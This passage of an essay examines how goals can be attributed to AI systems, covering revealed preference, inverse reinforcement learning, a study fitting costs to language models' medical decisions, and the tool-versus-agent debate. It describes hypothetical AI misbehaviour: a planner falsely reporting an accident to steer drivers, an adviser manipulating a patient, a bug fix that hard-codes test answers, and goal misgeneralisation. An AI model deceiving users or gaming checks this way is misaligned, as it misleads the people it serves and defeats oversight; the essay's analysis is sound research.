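Goldstein and Levinstein themselves think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a different agent, so that one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different answers.

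If the first reply is right, a researcher who collects answers from a thousand new conversations is surveying a thousand agents. Consistent answers would show that the agents were alike, not that any of them had lasting preferences. The second reply risks explaining too much, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody. Its proponents need to specify in advance what would please a given user. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing whether models use the same strategies in games when the prompts change.

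They leave the question of desires open, but expect representationalists, who hold that a desire is an internal representation with the right causal role, to find it easier to settle. Researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model, which they can't do with a human brain. Better access to the internals helps interpretationists only indirectly, because they judge desires by behaviour.

### Language agents with written goals

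In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a more confident conclusion about a different kind of system, the *language agent*. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with files that store its observations, plans and goals. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and aims. The program records what the agent observes, picks out the important memories, and has the language model write a daily plan, which the model can revise as things happen.

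One agent's description included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting everyone and asking what they would like to do at the party, then used their suggestions in its plans. A dispositionalist would say the agent was disposed to act in ways that would bring about a party if its beliefs were true. An interpretationist would find it difficult to make sense of those conversations without mentioning the party.

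Representationalists can point to the agents' memory files. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required beliefs and desires to have content that the world can match or fail to match, to have causal powers, and to behave roughly as they do in common-sense psychology. A written statement in an agent's memory that it wants a party meets all three conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the agents satisfy Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, with English as the language. The files also give these agents the lasting memory that many coding agents lack.

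The argument is strong by Fodor's conditions, but those conditions may be too easy to meet. The motoring club's clerk could work from a card that reads "the club wants quick, cheap journeys". The sentence has content, it affects what the clerk does, and anyone who reads it can predict the clerk's answers, but the desire it describes is the club's, not the clerk's. Similarly, a sentence that a programmer wrote into an agent's file might state a goal that the agent serves but does not itself have, or one that belongs to a character the language model is playing.

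Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Chris Heathwood's related distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on every radio he saw, though he had no interest in hearing anything. In that state, he would pass any consistency test that offered a choice between radios on and radios off. On Heathwood's view, satisfying a disposition like this does a person no good.

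If only attraction counts, we need to know what attraction would be in a machine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent may be genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses that action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, rather than out of habit or because something interfered with its reasoning. The Smallville agent would qualify because it invited its neighbours in order to hold the party, but the planner with the stored list would not. However, the trustee also chooses the safest bond by reasoning about how to protect the child's money, and she may not find anything about the bond attractive.

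## Why recovering a goal requires knowing beliefs and planning method

When the toll on road A drops to 3, the route planner should switch from B to A. But suppose its traffic feed wrongly lists A as closed, so it keeps sending drivers down B. An observer who assumes the planner has accurate information about which roads are open will conclude that it ranks B above A even at the lower toll, and therefore counts each unit of toll as more than 2.67 minutes, when it actually counts each unit as 2 minutes.

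A consistency test won't reveal the mistake. With the toll at 5 and B closed, the planner chose A over C, which requires a weight below 3. A weight of 2.8 fits both choices, so the observer has a consistent ranking and no reason to doubt it. The error becomes apparent only when someone repairs the feed and the planner switches to A.

### Choices reveal preferences only given beliefs

Hausman's main objection to identifying preference with choice is that preferences determine choices only in combination with beliefs. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) calls this the argument from belief. His example is Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he believes it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about what he will choose to eat. Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually avoid the problem by assuming that people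 know everything relevant about the options.

The planner's choice of B at a toll of 3 has at least three explanations. The planner may have a weight of 2.8 and know the facts, or it may have a weight of 2 and believe either that A is closed or that the toll is still 5. Knowing either the weight or the beliefs would help us narrow down the other, but we can't determine either from the choice alone.

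Thoma's defence of revealed preference would treat the planner as choosing from the menu {B, C}, so its choice would reveal nothing about A. Hausman (2023) replies in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that we can then no longer observe what someone has chosen. Two planners might send drivers down B on the same morning but count as making different choices, because only one had A on its menu. To find out what each believes, we would have to assume something about what it wants.

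Economists can often learn people's beliefs by making a weak assumption of this kind. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) assumes that people want money and uses bets to find their beliefs. For various r between 0 and 1, a person can bet on an event and win $1 with probability 1 − r if it happens, or bet against it and win $1 with probability r if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a probability of q expects to win the first bet with probability q(1 − r) and the second with probability r(1 − q). The first is larger exactly when r is below q, so the value of r at which she switches bets is her probability for the event.

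Suppose she changes sides at 0.5 when betting on tails before any coin flips, at 0.55 after six heads in a row, and at 0.45 after six tails. Köszegi and Rabin think it far more plausible that she believes the gambler's fallacy, that tails is "due" after a run of heads, than that she enjoys betting on a change. This explanation also lets us infer her tastes from other choices. If after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse, and after six tails she prefers the opposite, we can conclude that she likes blueberries more.

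A person's choices can't establish that she values money equally whichever way a coin lands. Köszegi and Rabin answer that ordinary revealed preference also rests on assumptions that no choice can test. For example, if someone always picks cake over a painful death, her choices can't rule out that she would be happier with the death if somebody imposed it on her.

Researchers can also vary what the chooser knows. *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education* proves that such experiments can identify beliefs as well as preferences, and uses the method to study how parents in Rajasthan expect schooling to affect their daughters' marriages. We could tell the route planner that A is open and see whether it switches. This works only if the information changes the planner's beliefs but not its weight.

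### Any behaviour fits any goal

To recover a goal from choices, an observer has to know how the chooser plans as well as what it believes. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we could take beliefs as given, because belief and preference together are not sufficient for choice. A chooser also needs some way of turning what it wants into action, and it may do this badly.

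*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches someone act and tries to infer the reward function behind the actions. Researchers hope to use it to teach AI systems what people want. Most methods assume that people either choose the best action or make only random errors, but people also make systematic mistakes.

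In their formalism, a reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state of the world. A policy π specifies the action an agent takes in each state. A planning method p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion goes into p. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the agent's behaviour if

p(R) = π

The observer knows the environment and the agent's policy π completely, so watching the agent for longer would not help. But any reward function is compatible with any policy π under a planning method p that ignores the reward and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

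Three pairs fit any policy whatever:

- *The full optimizer.* R works like Shah's utility function, with 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and p picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- *The perfect anti-optimizer.* R gives −1 to the action that π takes and 0 to the rest, and p picks the action with the lowest reward.
- *The indifferent rule-follower.* R is 0 everywhere, and p returns π regardless.

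For the route planner, the first pair describes a system that wants to make exactly the choices it makes and always succeeds. The second describes one that hates every choice it makes, and the third describes one that wants nothing.

These differences matter to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. The *regret* of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy a helper might follow, some reward function makes the policy's regret at least half the largest regret possible. Because the agent's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, the helper can't rule that one out.

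### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Results like this often no longer hold if we assume that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A little extra code can turn the simplest pair that fits the behaviour into any of the three pairs above. The code applies the simplest pair's planning method to its reward to get the policy, then builds the new pair from that policy. Each of the three pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

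This result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is written as the single character 0 and every other pair is enormously long. The result assumes a reasonable language, in which the extra steps are short. Measuring simplicity by running time as well as length doesn't identify the correct pair either.

A fourth kind of pair is more troubling. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. The two pairs are about equally complex. The route planner, for example, computes a number for each road and takes the road with the lowest number. We have been calling that number a cost, but without changing the program, someone could call it a reward and say that the planner wants long, expensive journeys and is very bad at arranging them.

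Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider a reasonable interpretation of human behaviour is more complex than the three degenerate pairs. A reasonable pair has to get the size of every human bias right. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Critics reply that this shows only that the reasonable pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, they say, and the reasonable pair might be the shortest way to generate it. They also object that the same argument would justify replacing the laws of nature with a single law that lists every event in history. The best answer available to Armstrong and Mindermann is that the reasonable pair contains information about how far each decision falls short of the best one, whereas under the degenerate pairs every decision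 is perfect or every decision is as bad as possible. This is some reason to expect the reasonable pair to be longer, though a short program might conceivably work out people's biases from their behaviour.

Even if the critics are right about the degenerate pairs, simplicity still doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing the goal leaves every prediction of the agent's behaviour unchanged, but a helper who acted on the reversed goal would do the agent as much harm as possible.

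### Looking inside, and assuming more

Looking at the program can help identify the goal. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she decides to call. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confident play that he has those cards. The two goals are opposites in this hand. If Alice's algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she wants Bob to win.

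We can draw this conclusion only if we know what the parts of the algorithm stand for. In a talk on the same result, Armstrong shows a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences produce an action. Without the labels, we could swap the two and the diagram would make just as much sense. The number 2 in the route planner's program is ambiguous in the same way. We have treated it as the number of minutes a unit of money is worth to a driver, which makes it a preference. It could equally be an estimate that drivers queue for two minutes per unit of toll, in which case it is a belief and the planner's only goal is to save time. We could check whether the number changes when the queues disappear, but that test assumes that beliefs respond to evidence and preferences don't.

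Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about the agent's reward or planning method that no amount of observation can establish. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The proposed solution is to give a learning system a few of these assumptions and let it infer the rest from data.

It is unclear how many labelled examples a system would need to separate people's preferences from their biases. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", are enough for the system to start using everything psychologists and novelists have written about what people want. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and a psychology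 paper would be just more human behaviour for the system to predict. Commenting on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone watches television all evening but approves of exercising instead, the difference may point to a bias. But we still have to assume whether the behaviour or the approval is closer to what the person wants.

### Fitting costs to a language model's diagnoses

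In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to recover the goals of language models. They ask each model for its beliefs and assume that it plans by picking the action with the lowest expected loss, subject to random error.

The models read a description of a patient and either say whether the patient has a condition or defer. Two of the four tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, use real patient records. The other two, on fever and crying in children, use statistical models that clinicians specified. The researchers tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In a separate conversation, they asked the models for the probability that the patient had the condition.

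Let p now stand for that probability. The expected costs of the three actions are

diagnose illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

diagnose no illness: p × cost of a false negative

defer: cost of deferring

Inferring a model's goal from its choice requires knowing the probability it assigned to each outcome. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient as ill rather than healthy. If it gave illness a probability of 0.2, it must treat a false negative as at least four times as bad as a false positive. If it gave illness a probability of 0.5, it need only treat a false negative as at least as bad as a false positive.

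In a logit model, the random utility model described earlier, an action is more likely the lower its expected cost. The researchers choose the costs that make the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful. They then count how often the AI model's decision has the lowest expected cost, given the probability it reported and a set of costs. In the table, "stated costs" are the ones the AI model gives when asked about the task in general, and the other columns use costs fitted to its decisions under each prompt.

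| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs, ordinary prompt | Fitted costs, own probability supplied | Fitted costs, true probability supplied | Fitted costs, target costs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |

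With the ordinary prompt, the fitted costs account for between three fifths and four fifths of the decisions. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the researchers chose the costs to match these same decisions and because the models almost always deferred in some settings. A system that followed a fixed rule of deferring on every patient would score 100% with any low enough cost of deferral, so a high score doesn't rule out the indifferent rule-follower.

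The gap between stated and fitted costs is harder to dismiss, although the fitted costs have a built-in advantage. All the models tended to overstate how much worse a false negative is than a false positive, compared with what their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general didn't reliably help. The decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its stated costs in none of the diabetes cases and its fitted costs in 98.6% of them. A developer who asked this model what it was trying to achieve would have learned very little about what it would do.

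The researchers also told the models which costs to use, then refitted the costs to see how far they had moved. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction but often fell short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5's costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek R1's did so most often. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot.

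The original fitted costs had some predictive value. Yamin and colleagues used them to calculate how much each model's losses would fall if it fully adopted the target costs and kept its beliefs. The correlation between this predicted improvement and the actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they used the costs fitted after the instruction, but those costs were fitted to the same decisions that produced the actual improvement.

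### What a reported probability can stand in for

The method treats the probability a model reports as the one it acts on. Random errors in the reports have little effect on the results. When the researchers added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical fitted cost ratio under the ordinary prompt changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2%.

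The researchers also checked whether the reported probabilities leave out information the model has about a patient. If they leave nothing out, then among patients with the same reported probability, the model's decisions shouldn't correlate with who is actually ill. For three of the four models, the probabilities did worse on this test when the question also mentioned how bad mistakes would be. Mentioning this also changed the probabilities by more than they varied when the researchers repeated the same question. A probability of illness shouldn't depend on how bad a wrong diagnosis would be, so the researchers used the probabilities from the question that didn't mention it.

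None of these checks would detect a systematic difference between the odds a model reports and the odds it acts on. Suppose a model that can't defer considers a false negative four times as bad as a false positive. It will diagnose illness whenever the odds of illness are better than 1 to 4. If it always reports odds four times as high as the ones it acts on, it will appear to diagnose illness only when the odds are better than even. The fitted ratio will be one instead of four, and the consistency score will be perfect. Letting the model defer doesn't help, because the fitted utilities can still shift to compensate for the distortion.

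Bets like Köszegi and Rabin's would connect a model's probabilities to its choices, but they work only if the chooser wants the winnings, and it isn't clear what a language model would want to win. Supplying the true probability is more practical, and it raised the consistency scores to about 90% or more. It also changed the costs, since the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. When Yamin and colleagues predicted the benefit of better probabilities, their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with what happened if they held the original costs fixed, and 0.75 if they let the costs change. The costs recovered by supplying the probability may describe quite well how a model decides when it is told the probability, but they don't explain its decisions when it has to judge the probability itself.

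## Tool AI and agent AI: whose goal a ranking of plans expresses

Suppose the route planner runs on a driver's phone, which displays road B, and in a self-driving car, which takes road B. The phone and the car rank the roads identically, so they pass and fail the same consistency tests. Yet many people would say the car is trying to get somewhere and the phone isn't.

### Karnofsky's distinction

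Holden Karnofsky drew attention to this difference in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed MIRI. The institute expected very capable AI to follow a utility function, and it wanted to work out in advance how to make that function "Friendly", meaning in line with human values. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reproduces the relevant part of the critique, gives his definitions of two kinds of program:

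- A tool works out which action would score highest on some parameter P, given the data it has. It then reports the result in a readable form, with the action's likely effects and other actions that score well.
- An agent works out which action would score highest on P in the same way, and then carries it out.

Karnofsky's main example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. There is no reason the program would trick anyone into accepting its suggestion. Karnofsky grants that some utility function fits the program's choices, as one would fit any choices, but says that no such function drives them.

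He argues that in almost all modern software, programmers can separate working out the best action from performing it, so they can replace the second step with a report. The resulting tool's two steps, separately or together, don't instruct it to maximise P. He concludes that describing such a program as wanting something is a category error.

### Whether a separate execution step matters

Being able to separate a program's planning from its acting isn't enough to show that the program has no wants, because the two can be separated in agents too. The self-driving car's program has one part that scores roads and another that turns the wheel. People can also plan without acting. A prisoner may work on an escape plan for years without trying it, and want to get out the whole time.

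*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's goal-directedness, its intelligence and its *affordances*, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, in the paper's example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Such a person still wants things. Deleting a program's execution step likewise removes its affordances, and whether a goal remains depends on what the rest of the program does.

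Nothing in the phone's route planner favors deceiving drivers, because its scores don't account for how drivers respond to the display. Suppose another planner scores messages instead of roads. If it shows drivers the true totals, 60% take B, with a total of 38, and 40% take A, with a total of 40, for an average of 38.8. If it falsely reports an accident on A, 95% take B and the average falls to 38.1. A program that picks the message with the lowest average will choose the false report, even though it only displays text.

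Drexler (2019) makes a similar distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Optimising advice for the results of giving it favours manipulating the client, but optimising for the results a plan would have if the client followed it does not. So Karnofsky is right about Google Maps as he describes it, but to tell whether the same is true of another program, we have to know what it scores, not just that it ends with a report.

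Reporting a plan instead of executing it gives a person the chance to reject it. *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person would reject the first plan, but an agent that ranked it first would carry it out. Both plans score well on preventing suffering, so the AI's ranking is a poor guide to what the person wanted, and the person's own choice from the list is a better one.

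### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that tool AI sounds simple only because we describe it in English. Karnofsky had sketched a program that turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the best action. Yudkowsky says this sketch doesn't explain how the program would understand what the user wants, predict consequences, find a good plan without checking every one, or explain the plan to the user.

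The search affects what an observer can infer from a recommendation. Route planners don't check every route, and some fast methods guarantee only that the chosen route's score is within a known factor of the lowest. With a margin of 10%, our planner could recommend A, which scores 40, even though B scores 38. An observer who assumed that A was the best route by the planner's own standard would conclude that the planner counts each unit of toll as at most 1.6 minutes, when it counts each as 2. Yudkowsky expects a much more general planner's answers to depend on which plans its search can easily generate, as well as on its goal.

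Having to explain its plans can also lead a tool to choose words for their effect on people. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers might therefore require plans that people can understand, but the program must then predict how people will react. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

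In the comments, Karnofsky proposed avoiding this with a fixed method of explanation not driven by a utility function. He illustrated the idea with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it and answer questions about the policy's effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more of the process only once they trusted the results.

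Yudkowsky replied that AIXI has nothing readable to print, because it predicts only its own sensory input, using a vast range of programs that may represent the world in ways no human would recognise. A program also needs information about what the listener cares about to produce a useful summary. If one plan for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection and another saves it, a program that has no information that music is valuable may not mention the difference.

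Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps also has limited inputs and calculates in ways he couldn't follow, yet its developers found a way to display routes so that people understand them. Yudkowsky doubted that much more complex systems would be so easy to explain. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought working out why it made a given prediction would be much harder. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out.

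The music collection example shows that a tool can express someone's values without having a goal. Any summary leaves out most of a plan's effects, and somebody has to decide which to include. If our planner's designer shows minutes and tolls but not the risk of flooding, that decision will affect which roads drivers take.

### Whether tools stay tools

Another objection is that people will not be satisfied with tools. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that human approval is a bottleneck. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs to reach a decision, speeding up the rest can't more than double its speed. Human help can also become a handicap. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games. Drivers, moreover,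 want good directions only so that they can reach their destination.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up. An agent can always imitate a tool by only communicating, so given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should do at least as well as the tool.

Karnofsky had already answered versions of both arguments. He said that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more, and that people can gradually let it collect some kinds of data without asking. If competitors rush to build agents to gain power, he thought the remedy was security measures to stop them, since people in such a hurry would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness anyway.

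Branwen's arguments are good reasons to expect people to build agents, but they don't show that tools already have goals. It is the makers and users of tools who want them to be agents. A program that chooses which part of an image to process is acting in a sense, but it needn't be trying to change anything outside itself.

Karnofsky later gave up much of his position. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls guessing that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why experts weren't worried about AI. He came to think that no field had the relevant expertise. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, may make agents easier to build than tools, and that it seemed to make the transparency he had counted on very hard to achieve.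 He still saw some potential in tools.

Drexler's alternative is to build many services, each with a limited task, with agents as one kind of product among others. He argues that optimising a system for a task limited in space, time and scope restricts what else it can do, just as a race car can't carry a load of passengers. He also argues that a system that learns human-like abilities by exploring need not acquire anything like a person's life goals.

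A limited service can still work against its user. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. His claim that an efficient translation program will never plan a vehicle's path fits today's systems badly, because the same language model can translate a letter and plan a journey. Such a model has the skills for other tasks, so the limits on its task have to come mostly from its instructions and permissions. But Drexler's separation of skills from goals doesn't depend on systems being narrow, so general ability alone doesn't refute it.

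### Whose preferences a recommender reveals

When a program only advises, its choices are recommendations. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI system that has a strict ranking of the options but may misunderstand which ones are available. For example, when a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, a system that understands "economics" too broadly might recommend one from a political science journal.

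An *interpretation operator* I represents the misunderstanding. It turns each menu S into the set I(S) that the system actually considers, which may leave out options or add ones that aren't available. The system recommends the option in I(S) that it ranks highest. Kops and Tsakas require only that I be *monotonic*:

if S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T)

Adding options to a menu therefore never removes any from consideration. If the system recommends y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that includes all the same options, it must rank x above y, because it was still considering y when it recommended x.

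Suppose a driver ranks three roads, with B first, A second and C third, and consults two assistants. The first thinks that "C" is another name for A. The second ranks the roads as the driver does but mixes up their names, taking A for C, B for A and C for B.

| Open roads | Driver's choice | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | C |
| B | B | B | A |
| C | C | A | B |
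| A, B | B | B | A |
| A, C | A | A | B |
| B, C | B | B | B |
| A, B, C | B | B | B |

The first assistant agrees with the driver whenever more than one road is open. But it never considers C, so its recommendations show only that it ranks B above A. If somebody corrected the misunderstanding, it might turn out to rank C above both. As Kops and Tsakas warn, recommendations can match a user's preferences even when the ranking behind them doesn't.

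The second assistant shares the driver's ranking but recommends a closed road when A and C are open. Its answers to menus with one road show how it mixes up the names, and its answers to the other menus then show that it ranks B over A over C. Kops and Tsakas prove that both the ranking and the interpretation can always be recovered if I(S) ⊆ I(T) holds exactly when S ⊆ T. Under that condition, the only possible mistake is to relabel the options, as the second assistant does.

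The second assistant violates WARP because it chooses A from {A, B} but B when all three roads are open. According to Kops and Tsakas, choices that satisfy WARP are those of a system that interprets every menu correctly and follows a single ranking. This holds only if the system always recommends something on the menu. The first assistant satisfies WARP as Kops and Tsakas write it, yet recommends A when only C is open. A researcher who skipped one-option menus because they leave nothing to decide would miss this mistake.

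Monotonicity is also essential. Without it, a system that always recommends an available option may overlook the others in any pattern, so we can't infer anything about its ranking from its recommendations.

Kops and Tsakas call the ranking the AI's own and ask whether it matches the user's. Where the ranking came from is a separate question. Suppose the company behind the planner earns a commission on A's toll and has the program subtract 3 minutes from A's total. That lowers A's total from 40 minutes to 37, below B's 38. The planner now recommends A whenever A is open, and B when only B and C are open, so it satisfies WARP and never recommends a closed road. But the ranking serves the company, just as the trustee's choice of bonds serves the child.

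We can find out whose preferences the recommendations reflect by changing what one party wants and keeping everything else fixed. The ranking depends partly on the driver if A moves down when the driver ticks "avoid tolls", and partly on the company if A moves down when the commission ends. A tendency that depends on neither might be the program's own preference, but it might also be a fault. For example, the first assistant ignores C although nobody asked it to, and we wouldn't say that it dislikes C.

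### A language model in a loop

The phone and the car ran different programs, but today the same language model can answer a question and, inside a loop, carry out a long task. The loop is an ordinary program that gives the model an instruction and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes the next action, such as a search or a command. The loop runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

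Karnofsky's two steps are still separable here, because a programmer can delete the line of code that executes actions and leave the model giving advice. But the first step is no longer transparent in the way he expected, because a language model doesn't contain a list of actions, each scored on a known parameter. Branwen adds that GPT-3 could imitate agents convincingly although it was trained only to predict text, so a system that nobody built as an agent can still supply an agent's decisions.

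Suppose someone tells such a system to get them to Leeds by noon as cheaply as possible. It books a train, finds that the train is cancelled, and books a coach instead. We can test whether the goal belongs to the instruction, the loop or the model by changing each in turn.

If the instruction asks for the most scenic journey, the same model and loop pursue a different outcome. This suggests the goal comes from the instruction. But a short instruction leaves much undecided, such as whether to pay extra for a refundable ticket. It also doesn't guarantee what the system will aim at. Bengio and colleagues describe *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and testing but different behaviour in use.

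Without the loop, the model would recommend the train and nobody would notice the cancellation. Switching to the coach is evidence of a goal because it reaches the same outcome by other means. The model and the loop produce this behaviour together, but the loop contains nothing about Leeds and would work equally well with any other instruction.

Replacing the model may change how the system fills gaps in the instruction. If one model chooses trains over coaches whenever the instruction allows either, whichever loop it runs in, and another model doesn't, the tendency belongs to the model. That tendency is a better candidate for the model's own preference than the aim of reaching Leeds, though it might still reflect what the developer wanted or an accident of training. So it seems best to say that the whole system has the goal of getting the user to Leeds, which the instruction specifies, and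 that the model may add preferences the instruction doesn't mention.

### An AI that only explains

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building *Scientist AI*, a capable system without goals. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training would reward good explanations of what it observes, not success in the world or answers that please people. They present this research plan as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading companies are building.

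Karnofsky's tool looks for the action that scores highest on P. A Scientist AI asked about the three roads would only give the probability of arriving within 40 minutes on each. Somebody else would have to decide how much a toll matters and rank the roads.

To keep goals from emerging, Bengio and colleagues would fix the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world. They would also ask the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. Otherwise, an election forecast could change the result, and a system might learn to influence the result to match its forecast instead of predicting it accurately.

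This precaution can make predictions inaccurate when people act on them. Branwen remarks that drivers become "appendages" of a navigation program, because their response to its directions changes the traffic. If the program forecasts that B will take 38 minutes, assuming nobody sees the forecast, and thousands of drivers then see it and choose B, the forecast will be wrong. Correcting for their response would make the forecast more useful, but would bring back the influence that the precaution was meant to exclude.

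Branwen's economic argument also applies, since people who want results may prefer an agent to an adviser. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours agents, and call for international coordination. They also accept that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happens after each action. The same loop turns a language model into an agent. To prevent misuse, Bengio and colleagues would rely on technical guardrails, security and the law.

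One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail on other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. Suppose it estimates the risk of one action at 0.5% and another at 2%. A 1% limit allows only the first, and a 3% limit allows both. An observer who saw only which actions it blocked could not tell whether the limit was cautious or the estimates were pessimistic. But people set the limit and can read the estimates separately. If the estimates are honest, the guardrail's choices reveal a preference about risk that belongs to whoever set the limit.

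## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

A consistency test checks only whether some ranking fits a set of choices. To test for goal-directedness, researchers name an outcome and check whether assuming that the system aims at it predicts the behaviour better than a rival explanation does, or they change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. The travel system switched to a coach when the operator cancelled its train to Leeds, which is better evidence of a goal than a long record of train bookings would have been.

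A success rate often can't replace such tests. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, call for behavioural tests of AI agents and describe two programs that fix a bug. One repairs the fault, and the other hard-codes the right answers for the cases the developer checks, so both pass every check. In general, a score fails to identify a property if two policies can get the same score but differ in that property. A good behavioural test gives different results whenever the property differs. The planner with the formula and the planner with the stored list both find the best road every morning while the toll stays at 5, but their choices differ when the toll drops to 3.

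### Changing what an action achieves

Psychologists have long used a test of this kind on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food worthless to the rat, for example by pairing it with illness. The rat should now press less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on if pressing had become a habit. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that moderately trained rats tend to press less and extensively trained rats tend to carry on, so the same action can stop being goal-directed with practice.

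*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes the same experiment for AI agents. Researchers would train an agent with rewards, then set one reward to zero in a separate phase or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The paper warns that a system can solve a simple task in many ways, so behaviour alone rules out few explanations. A learner that stores only which situations tend to follow others would also pass the test, even though it doesn't work out a plan.

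*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gives it a 70% chance of the cheese and going left gives it 30%. If the experimenters make the cheese more likely to be on the left and the mouse learns of this, a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will switch. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

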